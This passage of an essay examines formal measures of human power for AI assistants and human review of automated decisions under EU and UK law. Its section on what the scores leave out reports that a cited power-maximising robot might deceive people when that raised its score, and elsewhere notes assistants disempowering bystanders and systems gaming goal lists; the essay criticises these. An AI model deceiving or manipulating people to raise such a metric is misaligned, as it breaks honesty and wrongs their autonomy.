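Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms. The first four require power to depend only on how many goals have each value of *C*, not on which goals they are, and to rise whenever any *C* rises. They also require that a goal equally attainable in two situations not affect which situation ranks higher, and that adding an unattainable goal change nothing. Any measure that satisfies these four axioms must apply the same function to each *C*, add up the results and perhaps rescale the total.

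The fifth axiom is a preference for reliability. If someone becomes less likely to attain a difficult goal and more likely, by the same amount, to attain an easier one, her power goes up. The conversion must therefore give extra weight to high values of *C*. The sixth axiom requires that delaying every goal equally not change which of two situations ranks higher. Raising *C* to a power is the only conversion that also meets this condition.

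The last axiom requires a person's power in two unconnected parts of life to sum to their total power across both. A person who can achieve any of four things at home and either of two things at work can achieve eight combinations. The logarithm turns this multiplication into addition, so 2 bits at home and 1 bit at work make 3 bits.

The formula for *C* has a weaker basis. The axioms allow several forms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest. They suggest setting *ζ* to 2, partly for symmetry. A person who fully controls which of *k* results occurs has power log₂ *k*, and only *ζ* = 2 gives her the opposite value, −log₂ *k*, when chance alone picks among *k* equally likely results.

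The preference for reliability ranks a choice between two certain outcomes above a choice between two coin tosses, as in Heitzig and Potham's example, but it can also rank having no choice above having an unreliable one. Suppose a care home offers soup or a sandwich, and its kitchen sends each resident the dish she asked for 70% of the time and the other dish otherwise. Ignoring delay, her power over lunch is log₂(0.49 + 0.49), or about −0.03 bits. If the home gives everybody soup, her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The formula therefore ranks compulsory soup slightly higher, and many residents would disagree. With *ζ* at 1.5 the ranking reverses, so a setting that Heitzig and Potham chose partly for its symmetry can decide whether residents keep a choice.

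*C* has an important advantage over empowerment because it depends on a model of how people actually pursue their goals, including their mistakes. An assistant that maximises empowerment would keep adding items to a menu indefinitely. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their assistant would stop at about (*e*^*β* − 1)/(*ζ* − 1) items, where *β* measures how reliably the person picks the item she wants. If *β* and *ζ* are both 2, it would stop at about six. They also show that their robot would sometimes ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and *γ* is 0.99, the robot asks once before it obeys.

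### Three control panels

An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. A care home plans to install a panel of buttons beside a resident's bed, and she will press one button at a time. At any moment she wants one of four things, each equally likely: a carer, a higher bed, open curtains or a warmer room. She starts with none of them, and the results of pressing a button are immediate, so there is no delay to discount.

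The first panel has four buttons that reliably do the four tasks. The second lets her choose among 64 wallpapers for its screen but can't do any of the tasks. The third has the same four buttons as the first, but the electrician has wired each one to the wrong task. The button for a carer raises the bed, the button for the bed opens the curtains, and so on.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares such cases using another quantity, goal revelation, which is the mutual information between a person's goal and what happens afterwards. Goal revelation measures how much an observer who sees the results could learn about what the person wanted.

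| Panel | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four working buttons | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 64 wallpapers | 6 bits | 0 bits | minus infinity |
| Four buttons with the wrong wiring | 2 bits | 2 bits | minus infinity |

The scores of minus infinity occur because every *C* is zero, and a logarithm falls without limit as its input approaches zero. Heitzig and Potham's own version always counts the present state as part of some goal, so power never falls below zero, and the working panel still scores highest.

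Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the quantities always stand in this order:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from her actions ≤ empowerment

They calculate the floor, a minimum for goal revelation, from individual power. An observer can guess the resident's goal by assuming she wanted whatever happened. If the panel usually gives her what she wants, this guess is usually right, so the results must reveal a lot about her goals. With four goals and buttons that each work 90% of the time, the floor is about 1.37 bits if *ζ* is 1, a value Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow. With perfect buttons, it is the full 2 bits.

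The other steps in the chain are simpler. Her goal can affect the results only through her actions, so the results can't carry more information about her goal than about her actions. Empowerment is the maximum information that any way of mixing actions can transmit to the results, and her actual behaviour is one of those ways, so it can't transmit more than that.

The wallpapers show that a high number at the right-hand end doesn't guarantee a high number further left. If the resident ignores them, her actions transmit no information. If she flicks through them at random, she determines 6 bits' worth of what appears on the screen, but nobody can tell from it that she is cold. She could agree with the staff that a picture of a beach means she needs a carer, but even a complete code like this would reveal only 2 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would still choose the wallpapers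 over the working buttons.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that such an error can be arbitrarily large. In their example, an assistant can enable either seven switches unrelated to anyone's goals or the controls for four goals. Over three steps, the switches provide 9 bits of empowerment and the controls about 3.7. They conclude that maximising someone's empowerment does not in general preserve her ability to attain her goals. This contradicts Du and colleagues' claim about autonomy, at least outside settings like their grid.

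With the miswired panel, the resident reveals what she wants but never gets it. A carer who knows the wiring can always work out exactly what she wanted, because a rising bed means that she asked for a carer. An assistant that learned to maximise goal revelation could not tell this panel from the working one.

The low score for the miswired panel also depends on the resident. If she learns the wiring, she can press the button for warmth to get a carer, and her power returns to 2 bits although the panel is unchanged. A resident with dementia may never manage this. The measure's ability to distinguish between these residents is a strength, but it works only if the assistant accurately models each one. An assistant that overestimates a resident's abilities will overstate her power.

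Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The order held in all 50,000 states. But empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest in only 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. In these simulations, every outcome was a possible goal for somebody and no controls were miswired, so real systems could show less agreement.

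For systems already in use, they propose a check based on records of what people wanted and what happened. Let *p* be the share of attempts in which the person got what she wanted, and *q* the share in which a goal picked at random would have come true. Then goal revelation is at least

*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

If a panel for four goals meets one goal at a time, *q* is 0.25. When *p* is 0.8, the formula gives about 0.96 bits. But the miswired panel, where *p* is 0, scores 0.42 bits, because failing every time is also a departure from chance. An auditor therefore has to check that *p* is higher than *q*. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the formula only for monitoring, because a system rewarded for its score would corrupt it. An agency using the formula would also have to record what claimants were trying to achieve, which is often missing from the file.

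### When helping one person costs another

The panel serves one resident, but an assistant usually works among other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies how an assistant affects bystanders, the people it isn't trying to help. A bystander is in much the same position as a decision subject. In one example, a manager's scheduling software keeps booking the few meeting rooms, leaving other staff with nowhere to meet.

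Their experiment used 400 computer-generated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked towards a goal, and whenever one arrived, a new goal appeared elsewhere. The researchers trained two kinds of assistant. One maximised a simpler version of the user's empowerment, looking three steps ahead, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

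The table gives the share of grids in which this happened. There were 100 grids for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Helped with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One pushed a box towards the bystander's goal, could not pull it back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Nothing in the assistants' objectives rewarded harming or protecting the bystander.

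The difference between the objectives could be due to chance for the two weaker assistants, but it is clear for the two stronger ones, especially when they could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the other assistant allowed for them by assuming that the bystander moved at random. A more capable assistant was not always more harmful, and its objective greatly affected how much harm it did.

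The percentages should not be applied to homes or offices, because the people were simulated and never adapted to the assistant, and the software that generated the grids placed boxes around the user at the start. The experiment shows only that an assistant can take options from one person while giving options to another, and that this is not necessarily rare.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on another 110 grids, in 106 of which the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals. They note that how much weight each person should get is a moral question with no obvious answer.

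A simple sum has the further weakness that it ignores how power is distributed. Two people with 2 bits each have a total of 4 bits, and so do two people of whom one has 4 bits and the other none. Heitzig and Potham's formula for a group distinguishes the two cases:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*), with *ξ* greater than 0

The sum runs over everyone in the group, and a larger *ξ* gives more protection to those with the least power. With *ξ* = 1, two people with 2 bits each score −log₂(¼ + ¼) = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has 0, they score −log₂(1⁄16 + 1), or about −0.09. Giving the stronger person more power can never raise this above zero, because it only shrinks her term in the sum, and the weaker person's term stays at 1.

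This form also comes from axioms. Under one, adding an all-powerful person to the group must not change the group's score. Under another, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must improve it. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to *k* others who have 1 bit each can justify reducing one person from 1 bit to 0, as long as *k* is no more than 2^*ξ* − 1. With *ξ* = 1, this guarantee covers gains to only one other person. To protect one claimant's last real choice against any benefit to a million others, *ξ* would have to be about 20.

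A high *ξ* therefore works almost like a constraint, although the formula still uses weights. Heitzig and Potham also describe a true constraint, under which a robot may pursue some other purpose but may not take any action that would lower people's combined power in the long run. This seems better suited to a public office, whose purpose is to pay benefits rather than to maximise anyone's options.

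The group score is unsuitable for comparing groups of different sizes. With *ξ* = 1, one person with 2 bits scores 2, two such people score 1, and three score about 0.4. A care home could keep its score higher by refusing new residents. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics are likely to arise in very large settings, but this one already arises in a group of three. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave tests to later work.

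### What the scores leave out

None of these measures depends on whether a person's goals are her own. Heitzig and Potham leave this out deliberately. They argue that people's goals change and that nobody can identify them reliably, so an assistant is safer if it makes many goals attainable than if it acts on a guess. They add that an approach based on people's values would require AI to understand even more about the people it serves. This is a good answer to the worry that a machine will impose its idea of what someone wants. But a system could reshape a person's preferences without changing her score.

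The scores also leave out most of what matters about how people are treated. The unconscious patient whom the hospital robot left uncovered in a corridor could not influence anything. If "covered" and "uncovered" are the two possible goals, one of them is certain to hold whatever she does, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits whether she is in the corridor or behind a curtain. The two scores must be equal under the axiom that makes power independent of which goals a person can attain.

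Ruiz-Serra and colleagues can partly answer this, because they allow goals about a whole course of events, such as "never enter the room". A resident's goals could then include having a carer wash her in private. But that goal would carry no more weight than a choice of wallpaper. Tests such as HumanAgencyBench, which examine how chatbots treat users in conversation, come closer to what is missing.

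Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might deceive people if false beliefs about one another would help them coordinate and attain more of their goals. They suggest adding a penalty to the objective when people's beliefs differ from the robot's own model of how others behave. But they write that it is unclear whether such deception is undesirable, since it would occur only when it increases total power. That reasoning holds only if power is the only thing at stake. On Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy, manipulating how people reflect wrongs them even if they end up with more options.

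They also make their robot cautious. They expect their measures to miss some important aspects of power, so the robot tends to choose the action with the highest score but doesn't always do so, and the strength of this tendency is adjustable. This limits the damage from an omission when the missing aspect varies by chance. It would help less with deception, which the robot would choose more often because it raised the score.

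The list of goals may be the most serious problem, because whoever writes it can change the result without changing anything for the resident. The second panel had no power because the home listed four tasks and no wallpapers. If the manufacturer lists only the wallpapers, each as a separate goal, the second panel has 6 bits of individual power and the working panel has none. If the list contains all 68 items, the second panel still has more power than the working panel, 6 bits compared with 2.

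Heitzig and Potham recognise this, and write that a separate list of goals invites distortion and manipulation because some goals come in many more variations than others. They therefore drop the list and treat every possible state of the world as a goal. But a screen with a different wallpaper is a different state, so the manufacturer still gets the answer it wanted unless the robot's model of the world leaves wallpapers out. Whoever chooses how detailed that model is therefore decides whether wallpapers count. Heitzig and Potham include both the level of detail and the choice of goals among the things that independent critics should attack, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could game the choice of goals.

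Heitzig and Potham also suggest weighting goals by how likely the person is to have them. An assistant that noticed the resident often felt cold and never changed her wallpaper would soon prefer the working panel. This seems right, but it requires guessing the person's goals, which the measure was supposed to avoid, and a wrong guess could again lead the assistant to block one of them.

The home could instead ask its residents to write the list. They would probably include the carer and the heating, count all the wallpapers as one item, and add things the manager had not considered, such as being able to lock the door. For residents who can no longer contribute, staff or relatives would have to decide, and they might leave out things the residents would have included, such as the lock.

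## Human review and intervention in law and practice

A rule or a score can only account for what its designers anticipated. The usual safeguard in other cases is a person who can intervene, and lawmakers in particular rely on it. How much protection this gives depends on when the person intervenes, what they know and whether they can change the result.

### One refused loan

Suppose a plasterer asks his bank for €8,000 to replace his van. A credit agency gives him a score of 540, partly because its file on him includes an unpaid phone bill left by the previous tenant of his flat. The bank's software refuses everyone who scores below 600, so it refuses him.

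Meaningful human control is a property of the whole arrangement of people and software behind a decision. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for what a weapon did. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues try to make these usable for engineers in *Meaningful human control* (2021). The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, as mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and ignores humidity. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both how it works and what is morally at stake.

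The bank's refusal of the plasterer's application fails the tracking condition because it depends on somebody else's phone bill as well as on whether he is likely to repay. It could still meet the tracing condition if the bank's head of credit knows that agencies sometimes mix up tenants and understands how a refusal affects a man who needs a van to work. Neither condition requires anyone to look at his application. A fully automated process can therefore be under meaningful human control, while having a clerk confirm every refusal may not be enough if the clerk doesn't understand the score.

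Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses the narrower term "intervenability" for systems that let people see what an automated process is doing, change it temporarily or for one case, and then allow it to continue. A loan officer could put the refusal on hold until new information arrives, or replace it with an approval. With more effort, the officer could remove the phone bill from the data for this one calculation and see whether the score passes 600. The system would remain unchanged for the next applicant. Herrmann wants such interventions to be exceptional, so if officers had to remove other people's bills every day, the bank should repair or replace the software.

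This control belongs to the bank's staff, so the plasterer benefits only if an officer opens his file and suspects that the bill isn't his. Nothing in the file suggests that it isn't.

After-the-fact review usually starts when the person affected by a decision complains. The plasterer asks for the reason and sends a tenancy agreement showing that the bill is older than his tenancy, which neither the software nor the officer had information about. Someone at the bank then decides again. But he first has to find out that the bill counted against him, and by the time the bank replies, a builder may have given his next job to someone who already has a van.

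### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Two of its three exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The third applies when EU or national law authorises the decision, as it may for a benefits office, and that law must contain its own safeguards.

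Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened Article 22. In the first, a lender had rejected a loan applicant after receiving a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny making a decision, the lender would be unable to explain the score, and the applicant could not get an explanation from either. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds companies even if nobody invokes it. The ruling suggests that a bank can't avoid the article by having an employee sign off on whatever outcome the score indicates.

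The second ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, came in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessor had used their data to reach the result. Providing a mathematical formula isn't enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority has to weigh that claim against the person's right to one. Telling the plasterer that he would have scored 640 without the phone bill would probably satisfy this standard, and he would know what to dispute.

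In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The package cannot become law until they negotiate a final text with the European Parliament, which has yet to adopt a position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

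### The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. One ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Others cover the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or poverty, certain kinds of social scoring, and most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. The harm condition makes the ban on manipulation fairly narrow, so it would probably not cover the health app that secretly used a man's dread of disappointing his daughter to keep him sober.

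Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for benefits or job applications. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

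The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, and some further bans since 2 December 2026. The oversight duties were due in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers have since updated. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act too demanding and complains that the amendment mostly provided extra time.

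Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so developers still have little official guidance on what effective oversight means in practice. Most developers will also judge their own compliance, a point Orwat and colleagues made about the original proposal.

Article 7 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only one of these provisions to name both human dignity and individual autonomy. It requires states to adopt or maintain measures that respect them throughout the life of an AI system, and lets states choose the measures. The plasterer could make little direct use of it. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.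 The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 but is not a member of the Council. In mid-2026 the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy*, still listed no date for it to take effect for the EU.

### Platform work and the British rules

The EU's Platform Work Directive has the most detailed rules on review. It covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand an explanation and a review of a decision that software made or supported, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish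 them for doing so.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that all but four missed the deadline. The day before it, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) wrote in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about half of the countries without a law were debating one. They put the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million. A directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until it is written into national law, so couriers in most of the EU can't yet use the directive's procedure against a platform, although Article 22 of the GDPR may help.

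The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but relaxed its limits on solely automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there have been able to make significant decisions by software alone on almost any ordinary legal basis. The old ban now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. People still have the right to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also clarifies that a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a token signature should not exempt it from these rules.

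| Rule | Form | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Ban with exceptions, plus rights to a human, a hearing and a challenge | Both values |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Ban | Autonomy against manipulation, dignity against social scoring |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Procedure for developers | Both, but indirectly |
| AI convention, Article 7 | Duty on states, which choose the means | Both, by name |
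| Platform Work Directive | Ban on closing accounts by software, plus procedures and rights | Both |
| UK Act of 2025 | Rights after the decision, with a ban for sensitive data | Mainly autonomy |

The last column is partly a matter of judgement. The British rules protect autonomy because the plasterer can still challenge the refusal. They do less for dignity because he no longer has a general right to have a person consider his case before the bank refuses him, and if he never complains, a person might never consider it.

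### Why a reviewer might secure dignity

Most of these rules seem to rest on an argument about dignity. When a decision matters, the person it concerns has a claim to consideration by someone able to understand their case, and human review secures their dignity by providing that consideration.

The first premise is plausible, and the objection to judging people by statistical profiles rests on it too.

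The second premise is about what reviewers do, so it can be tested against evidence. To consider a case, a reviewer has to take in the facts, weigh them and be free to act on the result. Having a human officer does not guarantee this if the officer has thirty seconds for the plasterer's file or needs a manager's permission to disagree with the score.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong, because a reviewer can weigh a case carefully and still send a humiliating letter.

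### What reviewers do with the cases they see

Reviewers who are free to change an automated result often leave it alone. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas, writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019, reported that they changed fewer than one in a hundred. The reasons included lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. These reasons suggest that many staff were not considering the cases at all. The low rate alone would be weak evidence of this, since perfect software would need no corrections.

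Experiments can show more, because researchers know when the software is biased. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested about 1,400 professionals from banking and human resources in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's research centre. They made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

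In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job applicants for 16 occupations. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or when the advice favoured no race. When a simulated AI system favoured one race, they chose applicants of that race up to 90% of the time. No real jobs were at stake, so participants may have taken less care than recruiters would. But the Italian and German professionals, whose task resembled their own work, did not detect the bias either.

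Studies of real decisions have more mixed results. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. When overriding it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of those made overrides no better than random. The remaining 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They were more likely than the other judges to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

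A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to human judgement. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that showing a judge the algorithm's recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. Both studies measure accuracy by what defendants did after their release, so a judge gets no credit for mercy, which is one of the things people may want from a human.

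The best results come from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls about possible child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions in the same office and found that staff reduced the disparity in investigation rates between reports about Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced.

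The call staff had heard the caller's account, which the software did not use, and the best judges also drew on facts that the algorithm lacked. The experimental participants had much less information. Comparing different studies in this way isn't proof, but it suggests that reviewers do best when they know something the software doesn't. The second premise therefore holds for some reviewers but not for many others, and a law that merely requires a human in the process does not ensure that a person gets a reviewer for whom it holds.

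### Why better software makes review harder to justify

Some arithmetic shows why even a fairly good reviewer can make results worse. Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

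Review therefore reduces errors only if *eh* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 50 of them. A reviewer corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly reverses 4% of the correct refusals. The reviewer approves 30 people who will repay and 38 who will not, so errors rise from 50 to 58. If the software had been wrong about 200 people, the same reviewer would have cut the errors to 112. As software improves, a reviewer has to become more accurate to avoid adding more errors than they correct.

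A bank that counts every error equally would conclude that it should abolish the review. Applicants have reason to weigh the errors differently, because without the review 30 of them would have been refused loans they deserved, while the bank bears much of the loss from the 38 bad loans. A loan someone can't repay hurts the borrower too, though. The error rate also doesn't measure whether applicants got a fair hearing, which has value even when the refusal stands. A reviewer who reverses decisions more or less at random doesn't give them one.

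### Time, authority and information

One reply to this evidence is that organisations have rarely given reviewers a fair chance. Time is the easiest thing to check. If the bank refuses 2,000 applications a month and a proper review takes 20 minutes, it needs about 667 hours of work a month, or nearly five full-time staff. With two, it has about eight minutes per file. A regulator could learn a good deal about a review procedure by dividing the staff's hours by the number of files.

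Authority also matters. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. An officer who must justify every approval in writing, but can confirm a refusal with a click, has formal authority but a strong reason not to use it. Requiring the same effort for both decisions would remove that incentive. The Platform Work Directive addresses a more serious version of the problem by protecting staff who override the software.

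Reviewers can be given more information without being shown the score first. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that wrong advice reduced people's accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. The bank could have officers read the application and record a provisional view before they see the score. This takes longer, and it won't help the plasterer if the application doesn't show that the phone bill belongs to someone else.

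Organisations can also choose where in the process to put the reviewer. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe several options for AI agents in public offices. A checkpoint always stops the process at a fixed step until a person approves. With escalation, the agent refers a case to a person only when it detects a reason to, such as low confidence or contradictory data. Escalation saves staff time but would miss the plasterer's case, because the software registers no uncertainty about the phone bill. Safin and Balta also suggest letting an agent write only drafts that a person can easily change. If the bank sent the plasterer a draft refusal with its reason and a week to respond, he could correct the file before the refusal did any damage.

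The bank could test its reviewers by mixing a few applications with known errors into their ordinary files. The results would let it estimate *h* and *f*, which it can't do from a count of changed decisions. An auditor would still need to ask the reviewers what stops them from disagreeing with the score.

### Rights to contest

Another reply is that the person affected by the decision should supply the information the reviewer lacks. The plasterer knows more about his phone bills than anyone at the bank, and a right to contest the decision lets him use that knowledge. It also protects his autonomy in a way that an officer's private review does not, because he takes part in the decision.

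Appeals can change many outcomes, but they are a weak safeguard when few people use them. According to the American health research organisation KFF, patients appealed only 11.7% of the refusals to approve treatment in advance that private insurers in Medicare, the public programme for older people, issued in 2023. The insurers partly or fully overturned 81.7% of the refusals that patients appealed. Not all of the refusals involved software, and people probably appealed the cases they were most likely to win, so the other refusals may not have been wrong at the same rate.

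Orwat and colleagues explain why people may have particular reasons not to contest automated decisions. The criteria are hard to understand and may be protected as trade secrets, and when a system treats each person individually, people can't easily compare their treatment with anyone else's. They therefore struggle to notice that something went wrong, let alone prove it. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling helps only those who ask for an explanation.

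A successful challenge also corrects only one case unless the deployer looks for others with the same error, which Robodebt's administrators did not do. If the credit agency deletes the phone bill from the plasterer's file but keeps matching debts by address, the next tenant will have the same problem.

### Where review cannot help

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to do what these policies ask. Green also argues that oversight lends legitimacy to faulty systems. An agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human reviewer, who is then blamed for bad results they could not have prevented. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works.

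This reverses the usual burden of proof and seems right for decisions that can take away someone's income or home. It would still allow some automated lending, since a bank whose reviewers catch most of the planted errors could satisfy it. Barring banks from using scores would return many applicants to slower decisions by officers who have their own prejudices.

For some systems, human review can't work even if the reviewer has enough time and authority. Someone who doesn't know that an app is manipulating them has no decision to contest, so a ban protects them better than a right to review. Review also fails when the reviewer has nothing to check the output against. In one of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' examples, software uses recorded job interviews to score applicants' creativity and conscientiousness from their facial expressions, tone of voice and choice of words. Nobody receives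 an explanation of the scores, so a reviewer who sees that an applicant scored 43 for conscientiousness can't tell whether it should have been 70.

The AI Act bans most systems that infer emotions at work, but software that claims to measure character may fall outside that ban. Such software would then count as high-risk, and from December 2027 its developer would have to make it possible for a person to oversee it.

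## What people report when decisions and work are automated

Experienced dignity is the sense that others treat one as a person who matters, and experienced autonomy is the sense that one's actions are one's own choice. A researcher could ask the plasterer whether he felt respected when the bank refused his loan, and his answer would be evidence of experienced dignity. People can feel respected or free when they are not. The man whose health app secretly exploits his fears may feel entirely free, and the patient left uncovered in the hospital corridor felt nothing. People can also feel humiliated by a process that treated them fairly.

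Such reports are better evidence of harm to status dignity than of harm to intrinsic dignity or autonomy. Status dignity depends partly on how people see themselves, so a claimant who feels like a criminal after reading a letter has already lost some of it. Her feeling may also point to a violation of her intrinsic dignity or autonomy, but confirming that requires checking what the agency did.

### Three psychological needs

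Many questionnaires about experienced autonomy draw on self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who hold that everyone has three basic psychological needs. They define autonomy as acting willingly rather than under pressure, competence as feeling effective, and relatedness as feeling connected to other people. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, suggest that ready-made solutions from AI may make people feel more competent while threatening their autonomy.

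In 2018 Ryan, Dorian Peters and Rafael Calvo applied the theory to technology in a model called METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience). It separates six levels at which a technology can meet or frustrate the three needs: the decision to adopt it, its interface, the tasks people do with it, the wider activity those tasks belong to, the user's life as a whole, and society. The interface questionnaires cover matters such as whether an app offers useful options or feels controlling.

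The levels matter because people's answers can differ from one level to another. A claimant might find the benefits agency's online form easy to use but resent having no other way to claim. She might also feel less in control of her life because a delay has left her dependent on her brother. A survey that covered only the form would make the agency look good. At the level of society, asking users is not enough, because a technology also affects people who never use it.

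### "Reducing a human being to a percentage"

Some people, unprompted, object to automated decisions in terms of dignity. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud as they each read 15 invented cases. In every case, a computer had decided against someone, such as by refusing a loan or promotion or freezing a bank account. One participant complained that an explanation was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Another called a system rude, and a third disliked having no chance to negotiate. But one participant found it hard to pass moral judgement on a computer that only does what someone tells it to.

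The remark about percentages, which gave the paper its title, came from one person. The researchers also ran two online studies, but these left out the standard questions about respectful treatment, so they can't show how common the feeling is. In early trials, people had found those questions hard to interpret, partly because the cases were imaginary and partly because the questions suited human decision-makers better than computers.

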